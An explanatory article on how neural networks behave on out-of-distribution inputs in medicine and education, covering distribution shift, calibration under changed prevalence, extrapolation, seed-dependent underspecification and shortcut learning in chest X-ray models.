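# How neural networks behave on unfamiliar inputs in medicine and education

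## What it means for an input to be out of distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. Hospitals use neural networks to look for disease in scans, and schools and testing companies use them to score essays and identify students at risk of dropping out. An input is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different probability distribution than the training examples, and in-distribution if it comes from the same one. The network returns an answer either way. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) describe the danger as silent failure, in which a wrong diagnosis looks like any other output.

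Each training example is a pair, an input x (say, a chest X-ray) and a label y (say, "pneumonia"). The standard theory treats the pairs as independent draws from one joint distribution p(x, y), called the training distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Nobody can write this distribution down for chest X-rays. It reflects everything that determined which X-rays entered the collection and which labels they got, including the patients who came, the machine, and the radiologists' habits. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the average error on the examples is small.

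Developers keep some pairs out of training and measure the error on those afterwards. If the held-out pairs come from the same p(x, y), then with enough of them the measured error is close to the average error over the whole distribution. However many pairs are held out, the result doesn't show how the system will perform on a different distribution, just as a poll of Norwegian voters doesn't predict a Brazilian election. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) accordingly defines a diagnostic system's expertise by its score on the training distribution, and argues that a safe system should withhold a diagnosis on anything outside it. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that performance in use can be arbitrarily poor if nothing limits how far the distribution in use differs from the training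 distribution.

A network built to find disease in adults' chest X-rays might receive a child's chest X-ray. A network built to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina might receive a chest X-ray, perhaps because someone attached the wrong file. An essay scorer trained on student answers to one exam question, and on the marks human raters gave them, might receive an answer to a new question.

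The child's film still has a correct reading, though it differs from an adult's in more than size. *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models* (2024) lists poorly inflated lungs, awkward positioning, non-standard exposure, and clothing and medical devices in the picture. None of the retina network's possible outputs is a correct reading of the chest X-ray. The essay has a correct mark, but the criteria for it may have changed.

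### Ways a distribution can change

Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data behind a model and the data it receives in use. Researchers sort shifts by the part of p(x, y) that changes, and there are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label for a given input, p(y | x), stays fixed. In prevalence shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs with a given label, p(x | y), stays fixed. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes because the correct answer for the same input has changed. In semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the training classes.

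| Shift | Medical example | Educational example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The hospital buys a new scanner | Language learners start to take a test that only native speakers took before, under the same rubric |
| Prevalence | A model from a specialist clinic moves to general practice, where the disease is rarer | A dropout-risk model moves to a college that few students leave early |
| Concept | Doctors change the diagnosis that goes with a pattern on the film | The exam board revises its rubric |
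| Semantic | A film shows a disease that has no label in the model | A pupil's algebra error reflects a misconception missing from the model's list |

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example of concept shift from COVID-19. Someone reading a chest X-ray would have labelled patchy shadows as bacterial pneumonia before 2020, but might label them as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

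Covariate shift can harm a network's performance even though the right answer for each input stays the same. A network that had learned p(y | x) perfectly for every input would not be harmed, but real networks fit it only where the training data lie. Some also depend on shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Castro and colleagues state that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

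Prevalence shift is easy to confuse with concept shift because it also changes p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, the same hazy film is less likely to indicate a disease where that disease is rare. Under prevalence shift, how the disease looks and what counts as having it stay the same. This description assumes that the disease causes the image. To check that assumption, Castro and colleagues ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Such an edit would change a radiologist's reading but not a biopsy result. If a clinic knows its own prevalence, developers can correct for prevalence shift by reweighting the classes, without new labels. For a change in the labelling policy, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of calibrating the labels or annotating the data again.

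Different kinds of shift usually occur together. To distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) estimates the prevalence in the new data, adjusts for it, and checks whether a difference remains. If one does, covariate shift is present. The essay scorer also faces more than one kind of shift. An excellent answer to the new question would have earned a poor mark as an answer to the old one, so the correct mark for the same text has changed, unless the question itself is part of x.

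Researchers call an out-of-distribution (OOD) input near-OOD if it closely resembles the training data and far-OOD if it plainly does not. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a network that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by brain MRI. For that network, brain scans with stroke lesions are near-OOD and scans of the heart are far-OOD. For an essay scorer, an answer to a question similar to those in its training data is near-OOD and a pasted computer program is far-OOD.

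Distinguishing covariate shift from near OOD takes judgement. CT scans of the same people in the Alzheimer's data keep their correct labels, so strictly, they are only a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues still class them as near OOD because brain shrinkage, which matters for the diagnosis, is less visible on CT. Usage also varies. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most detection researchers use "out of distribution" only for new classes, which would exclude a child's film, but Hong and colleagues, writing about medicine, give such a film as an example of an out-of-distribution input.

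### Rare, ambiguous and hard inputs

A chest X-ray of an adult whose heart lies on the right side is rare, but if the hospital that supplied the training data sees such a patient every few years, the X-ray is still in-distribution, in a low-density part of the distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about outliers in general, which need not indicate a distribution shift. The network may well misread the X-ray, but a large enough held-out test already counts such errors at their natural rate. If the hospital treats only adults, the test cannot do the same for errors on children.

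An ambiguous input is one for which the evidence supports more than one label. Suppose experienced radiologists split evenly over a faint shadow. Then p(y | x) is near one half, and more films of the same kind will not change that. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A good network should spread its probability over both readings of the faint shadow, so an uncertain output does not prove that the input is unfamiliar. Nor does a confident output prove that the input is familiar. Li and colleagues note that a classifier for cats and dogs may give a confident answer to a picture of an airplane if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two animals.

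Whether an input is hard depends on the network. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. Two networks trained on the same data share a training distribution but will have different scopes. A network's scope excludes some in-distribution inputs, which produce ordinary errors, and includes some OOD inputs, so a system that rejected all OOD inputs would discard correct answers.

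### Why "new" cannot mean "not seen before"

No two scans are identical, so if an input were OOD whenever it was missing from the training set, every patient would be OOD. It is also too strict to call an input familiar only if it lies between the training examples. If each image is a point with one coordinate per pixel, the points between the examples are all their weighted averages, a region called the convex hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that new images almost never fall in this region. For points spread evenly through a ball, the number of examples needed for a new point to be likely to fall inside the hull grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. It is about 11 trillion at 100 coordinates, and a chest film shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000.

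Almost all test images also fall outside the hull of the training images when pixels are replaced with features computed by a trained network. Balestriero and colleagues used just 30 of 512 such features and found only 1% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, inside the hull. Networks still classify such test images well, so lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of misclassification.

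*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) calls data OOD when their probability density under the reference distribution is zero, as with a car in a dataset of animals. This definition works for the retina network's chest X-ray but less well for gradual change. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but one cannot tell from these figures at which step the photographs became OOD. They suggest that one could call a set of inputs OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold. This rule is unambiguous, but its answer depends on the network, and it cannot classify a single scan. In practice, it is safest to use "out of distribution" to describe where data come from, such as a different hospital, a different age group or a question nobody had set before.

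A further difficulty with large language models, which are networks trained to predict text from vast collections of it, is that outsiders mostly do not know what the collections contain. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers and found that training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Outsiders can try to infer whether a text was in the training set, usually by measuring the model's loss on it, or how badly the model predicts it, and counting it as a training example if the loss is below a cutoff. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that this method fails for the average text once the training set is large enough relative to the model, and *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly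 to the overlap between texts inside and outside the set. Even a reliable membership test would not settle whether an input is out of distribution, since an exam question absent from the training text may closely resemble thousands that were in it.

### Measuring performance when the data change

Sensitivity is the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, and specificity is the probability that a person without it tests negative. The probability that a patient's positive result is correct depends on both of these and on the disease's prevalence.

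Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and 180 of them test positive, along with 80 of the 800 healthy patients. So 180 of the 260 positives, or 69%, are correct. In general practice, where 2% of patients have the disease, 20 of every 1,000 are ill, and 18 of them test positive, along with 98 of the 980 healthy patients. With the same model, only 18 of the 116 positives, or 16%, are now correct. Likewise, if a dropout warning with the same sensitivity and specificity is used at a college where 2% of students leave, about five in six of the students it flags would have stayed.

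The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a test is used in a new setting. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable for practical purposes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) argues persuasively for more caution, because tests err most on people close to the line between ill and healthy, and clinics differ in how many such people they treat. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and specificity when it is used to distinguish clear hospital cases from orthopaedic patients, but 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in the general population. At 10% prevalence, a positive result in the general population is therefore correct half the time, whereas it would be correct 78% of the time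 using the hospital figures.

Both measures also depend on a threshold, since a network typically outputs a number which someone must turn into a yes or no. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease. (Essay scoring has its own measure of agreement with human raters, quadratic weighted kappa.)

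A model can have a good AUROC and still be badly calibrated. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect it. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and varied the class proportions in the test data, making the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. As the mismatch grew, calibration generally worsened, thresholds tuned on the development data stopped being optimal, and accuracy differed from its development value by as much as 0.18. Of 53 earlier papers using the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

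External validation directly tests a finished model on data from an institution or cohort that played no part in its development. Godau and colleagues call it indispensable even after a correction for prevalence. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) ran such a test with chest X-rays. They adapted eight networks to adult X-rays in three ways each, then compared AUROC, averaged over five labels, on adults and on children from a separate dataset. All 24 combinations scored more than ten percentage points lower on children. The combination that scored best on adults fell from 0.93 to 0.79. Another, with only its final layer adapted, fell from 0.81 to 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

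Age is only one possible cause. The two datasets may also differ in how the images were made, and some of the children's diagnoses were too rare for reliable estimates. The labelling differed too. Three radiologists read each adult training film, and a finding counted if any of them reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's film. A borderline shadow was therefore more likely to count as disease in an adult, so some of the apparent failure on children's anatomy may be concept shift.

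## What a network computes beyond its training data

A network that misreads children's chest X-rays still returns a probability for each one, although no training example determined what that probability should be. The probability depends on how the network's formula extends beyond the region where the training examples lie, which researchers call extrapolation. For one common family of networks, this extension is simple enough to work out by hand.

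### Straight lines

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the result through a fixed activation function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Here is a network with one input and three such units:

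f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

For x between 0 and 1, only the first unit is above zero, so f(x) = x. Between 1 and 2, the second unit adds 2(x − 1), so f(x) = 3x − 2. Above 2, the third unit adds another 2(x − 2), so f(x) = 5x − 6.

Suppose the training examples followed the curve x² between 0 and 3. The network matches the curve exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and is never off by more than 0.25 in between. Past 3, no further unit changes the slope, so the output keeps following 5x − 6 however large x gets. Below 0, every unit is off and the output is zero.

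| x | −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, x² | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 100 |
| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 24 | 44 |

Trained networks behave in much the same way. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 that continues beyond 3 roughly along the line 6x − 9. The problem remains with newer activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU often used in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks on x², and the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions, but along straight lines. At x = 200, a GELU network with 64 units returned about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000.

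When a network continues in a straight line beyond its training data, its answers are correct if the true relationship is also straight there. For example, a ReLU network trained on |x| extrapolates with almost no error, provided the training range includes the corner at zero. *Into the danger zone* (2026), on networks for scientific computing, points to a growing body of work in which trained networks generalise much further than pessimistic guarantees imply. An answer outside the training data is therefore right if the true relationship continues as the network's formula does, but the training data cannot show whether it does.

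### Certainty far from the data

A ReLU network with many inputs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This also holds for the convolutional networks used on images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out the consequences for classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

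A classifier computes a raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight ray. The regions where the logits are linear are convex, so a ray that leaves one never re-enters it, and because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. There, each logit is a straight-line function of α. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that region, for almost every direction the gap between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others grows without limit, and the probability of its class tends to 1.

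Suppose the logits in the last region are 2α and α + 2. At α = 3 the gap is 1 and the first class gets a probability of 73%. At α = 6 it gets 98%, and at α = 12 it gets 99.995%, though the network has learned nothing about inputs of that size. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. The probability still approaches 100%, but at larger values of α.

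The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. In one experiment, they ignored this maximum and multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

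Values in patient records have no fixed upper limit. A clerk who enters a glucose level in milligrams per decilitre when the network takes millimoles per litre makes the number 18 times too large. The argument about regions also holds when only one variable grows. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) describes tests that multiply a single variable in intensive-care or diabetes records, and notes that transformers built for tables are much less overconfident. Other uncertainty measures don't necessarily help. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves, under mild assumptions, that widely used uncertainty measures for ReLU classifiers settle at a fixed level far from the data, so an absurd value may not look more uncertain than a slightly unusual one.

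Hein's proof does not show how soon the last straight piece begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it can begin almost immediately outside the training range. Their first theorem assumes an infinitely wide, two-layer ReLU network trained to minimise squared error by infinitely small steps. For such a network, the slope of the output at distance t from the origin in any direction differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. They also trained finite networks of various depths and widths, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs just outside the training range.

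A second theorem shows that the same kind of network converges to the true function everywhere as training examples accumulate, if that function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or allowed only negative values, errors outside the training data were much larger.

More recent work limits how far these results apply to modern architectures. Many networks now include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves, again for infinitely wide networks, that one such step anywhere in the network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without this step, some training sets produce outputs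 that grow indefinitely. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) contains a similar proof for transformers that normalise just before the output.

If the logits have a ceiling, softmax confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. It can still be very high, because a gap of 7 between two logits gives 99.9%. A ceiling doesn't make answers correct, as Ziomek and colleagues stress, but it can reduce their error. The researchers trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using only small proteins. Networks with and without layer normalisation did almost equally well on small proteins, explaining about 60% and 58% of the variance. On larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50% and those without it 31%.

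### Drift towards a constant

Until about 2023, most researchers expected networks to be erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more orderly. As images or texts became less like the training data, the outputs for different inputs became more alike, and they moved towards the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would minimise the average training error if the network had to give the same answer to everything:

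c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss, the measure of error used in training, and the sum runs over the N training labels yᵢ. For a classifier trained in the usual way, the constant is the share of each class in the training data. If 20% of the X-rays in the training data show pneumonia, the constant is a 20% probability of pneumonia. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, the constant is the average training label.

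Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including one of skin images, for which the test images came from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar a new set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the constant.

Kang and colleagues traced this behavior to the size of the signals inside the network. Training makes each layer respond most strongly to a limited set of patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so each layer passes on a weaker signal, and by the last layers the constant bias terms mostly determine the output. When the researchers calculated what those layers would output with no signal, the result was close to the optimal constant.

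Some altered images were exceptions and pushed a network's outputs away from the constant. This happened with images altered on purpose to fool a network, and with photographs of faces covered in speckled noise. A network that predicted age gave older predictions as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Their evidence on text is weaker than their evidence on images because it comes from one collection of product reviews, and they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. A network tends to be less confident about its mistakes, so this selection alone would move the average output towards the constant.

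Confidence rises to certainty in Hein's results and falls in Kang's because the two change the input in different ways. A logit can be written as w·h + b, where h stands for the signals that reach the last layer, w for the weights on them and b for the bias. An unfamiliar picture of ordinary brightness tends to make h small, so the logit is close to b. Multiplying the picture by a large number makes h large, and b no longer matters.

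Hein's measurements show both effects in one network. The network, trained on CIFAR-10, gave its top class an average probability of 95% on ordinary test photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise. Multiplying the noise by about eight typically raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The 80% average is still far above the optimal constant, which is 10% for each of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes, so the drift toward that constant can be far from complete.

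Language models show a related pattern. Developers usually fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, its wrong answers tend to resemble the responses in the fine-tuning examples that were also beyond its knowledge. Developers can partly control this default by changing those responses to "I don't know", which makes the model give that answer more often to unfamiliar questions.

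### What to expect from an X-ray, a misfiled scan and an essay

The child's chest X-ray has pixel values in the usual range, so the limit in Hein's theorem is never reached. Kang's result suggests that the network's prediction will drift at most modestly towards the share of adults with pneumonia in the training data, because the film still contains ribs, lungs and a heart. But a child's normal anatomy could resemble a sign of disease in adults, as speckles resembled wrinkles, and then the network would be confidently wrong. None of the three results predicts which will happen.

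The chest X-ray sent to the retina network is much less familiar, so the output should drift more strongly toward the constant. This can mislead. If 10% of the training photographs showed diabetic eye disease, the constant is a 10% probability of disease, which looks like a fairly clear "healthy". Rocha and colleagues note that constants in general arouse less suspicion when they are plausible middling values than when they are absurd. The drift produces visible doubt only where the classes are about equally common, and some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs depend on such doubt.

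An essay scorer built on a transformer usually includes normalisation, so its marks shouldn't grow without limit. If its developers trained it on squared error, Kang's result predicts that its marks on a new question will cluster around the training average. Excellent and poor answers would then both get about 3 out of 6. The class average might look normal even though the ranking of students was mostly lost. This prediction extrapolates from work mostly on images.

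### Networks that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Many different networks can fit the same training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine curve and a polynomial that approximates it, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the measurements are noisy enough, no test on data between −π and π can show which of the two produced the data.

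D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that ordinary training procedures are often underspecified, meaning that they can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The network a procedure returns may depend on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines the network's initial parameters or the order of the examples.

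With underspecification, the defect changes from one training run to the next, and choosing the network with the best test score doesn't remove it. When a misleading feature helps predict the answers in the training data, however, every network trained in the same way should have much the same defect.

D'Amour and colleagues tested the idea on a system that detects diabetic eye disease. They took a network already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it ten times on retinal images from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. They compared the ten networks on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between networks on the new camera, by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of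 the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could therefore get well-calibrated risks from one network and poorly calibrated risks from the other, and testing on the familiar cameras would not have revealed the difference.

The evidence from their second medical experiment is weaker. They fine-tuned ten networks to classify skin conditions and compared accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The networks' accuracy seemed to differ more on some skin types than overall. To see whether small samples could explain this, they randomly shuffled the skin-type labels many times and recalculated the variation.

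| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out. With four independent comparisons, there is about an 11% chance that at least one p-value is 0.03 or lower by luck, and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

Fifty networks trained to classify everyday photographs, differing only in random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Starting from a network trained on a far larger collection improved the averages, but the results on altered photographs still varied several times more than those on the originals.

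Later work finds the same pattern in transformers. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers from scratch on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new geometry task, with questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on questions that mixed the two. The models' pretraining errors were within 5% of one another, and their median accuracy on the familiar kind of question was 89%. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models got above 30%.

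The cause was how each model represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal representations of a good one, the poor models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. The task is artificial, but copying representations also helped in two small language models trained on ordinary text.

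The clearest figures for a large pretrained system come from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model with two billion parameters on 460 hours of audiobooks, using six random seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied between seeds by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on volunteers' recordings from another collection. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on the volunteers' recordings. For a model four times larger, trained with three seeds, the figures were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Using more training data, with more variety, reduced the seed's effect on differences between demographic groups but did not eliminate it.

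The seed doesn't always matter this much. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports on four pretrained chest X-ray models, each fine-tuned with three further seeds. The standard deviation of AUROC was 0.001 or less for two of them, 0.006 for the third and 0.014 for the fourth. Three seeds is a small sample, but these differences are small compared with the drop of more than ten points between adults' and children's films.

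The effect of the random seed can also depend on what the network has to find. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems for outlining brain tumours on scans from African hospitals. Versions of one component that differed only in seed were as far apart as the two systems were when outlining the tumour core, but differed far less than the systems did when outlining the whole tumour.

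A hospital that compares two products on its own patients, using one trained network from each, may be measuring chance variation in training as well as the quality of the method. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes including this variation when calculating how likely a claimed advantage in medical imaging is to be false. A hospital that only wants to know whether a particular network works can test that network directly. But the result applies only to that network, so the hospital needs to test again if the vendor retrains it, even on the same data.

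## Features that predict the label only in the training data

A network can also fail on an input that looks entirely ordinary, because a feature it relies on no longer goes with the diagnosis. Researchers call this shortcut learning. An extrapolating network gives an answer that its training data did not determine. A network that uses a shortcut gives the answer that its training data support. (Essay scorers can have the same weakness if they rely on surface features such as length.)

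### A worked example

Suppose that half of the patients at hospital A have a certain disease, and that doctors send most patients they suspect of having it to a scanner that prints a small marker on each film. The marker is on 95% of ill patients' films and missing from 95% of healthy patients' films. A visible lesion agrees with the diagnosis 85% of the time. Hospital B has the same scanners but assigns patients to them at random, so the marker agrees with the diagnosis only 50% of the time there, while the lesion still agrees 85% of the time.

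| The model relies on | Accuracy at hospital A | Accuracy at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | 95% | 50% |
| The lesion | 85% | 85% |

On held-out films from hospital A, the marker scores ten points higher than the alternative, but at hospital B it predicts the label no better than chance.

Using both features doesn't solve the problem. If the marker and the lesion are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones, the presence of the marker multiplies the odds of disease by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the absence of the lesion divides them by 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7. For a film with the marker and no lesion, the odds at hospital A are therefore 19/5.7, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The best possible model for hospital A predicts according to the marker whenever the two features disagree, so it is also right only half the time at hospital B, where the probability of disease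 for the same film is 15%.

Such films make up 9% of the total at hospital A and 25% at hospital B, so the network was trained on many of them, and no single film shows that anything has changed.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that this happens in practice. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

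A network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals together. On each hospital's films separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained on one hospital alone. The combined score was higher largely because the network could tell the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861. On films from Indiana, where telling those two hospitals apart didn't help, the network scored 0.815.

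A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray film came from was correct for more than 99.9% of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It could use the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of a typical NIH film were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A network can identify the hospital, but a pneumonia model may not use this information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In each set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of these cases between the hospitals varied.

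| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on new films from the same hospitals, and the gap between their performance there and in Indiana widened. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 films there showed pneumonia.

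Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

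The training data for early COVID-19 detectors made shortcuts almost unavoidable. Many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites and about 112,000 other X-rays from the NIH. Networks trained on this dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia X-rays also did badly on the first dataset. The Valencia X-rays all came from one region, but those with and without COVID-19 came from separate collections.

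DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed it too. It also remained when they counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check addressed concept shift, a difference in what the label means from one dataset to another. The published films probably showed visible signs of the disease, while in Valencia a positive laboratory test was enough to label a film positive.

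They also edited the films by swapping the left/right markers between one with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 films, also raised the odds.

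The difference in patients' positions existed in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do well on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation can miss shortcuts. This limits what we can learn from tests of [deployed systems at new hospitals], which can only expose shortcuts that fail there.

Careful data collection can avoid at least some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

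### Age, sex and race

Networks can also estimate a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and use the estimate as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnostic task, the training method and the demographic attribute studied. They measured fairness mainly by comparing how often a network missed disease in different groups. Ordinary networks' miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

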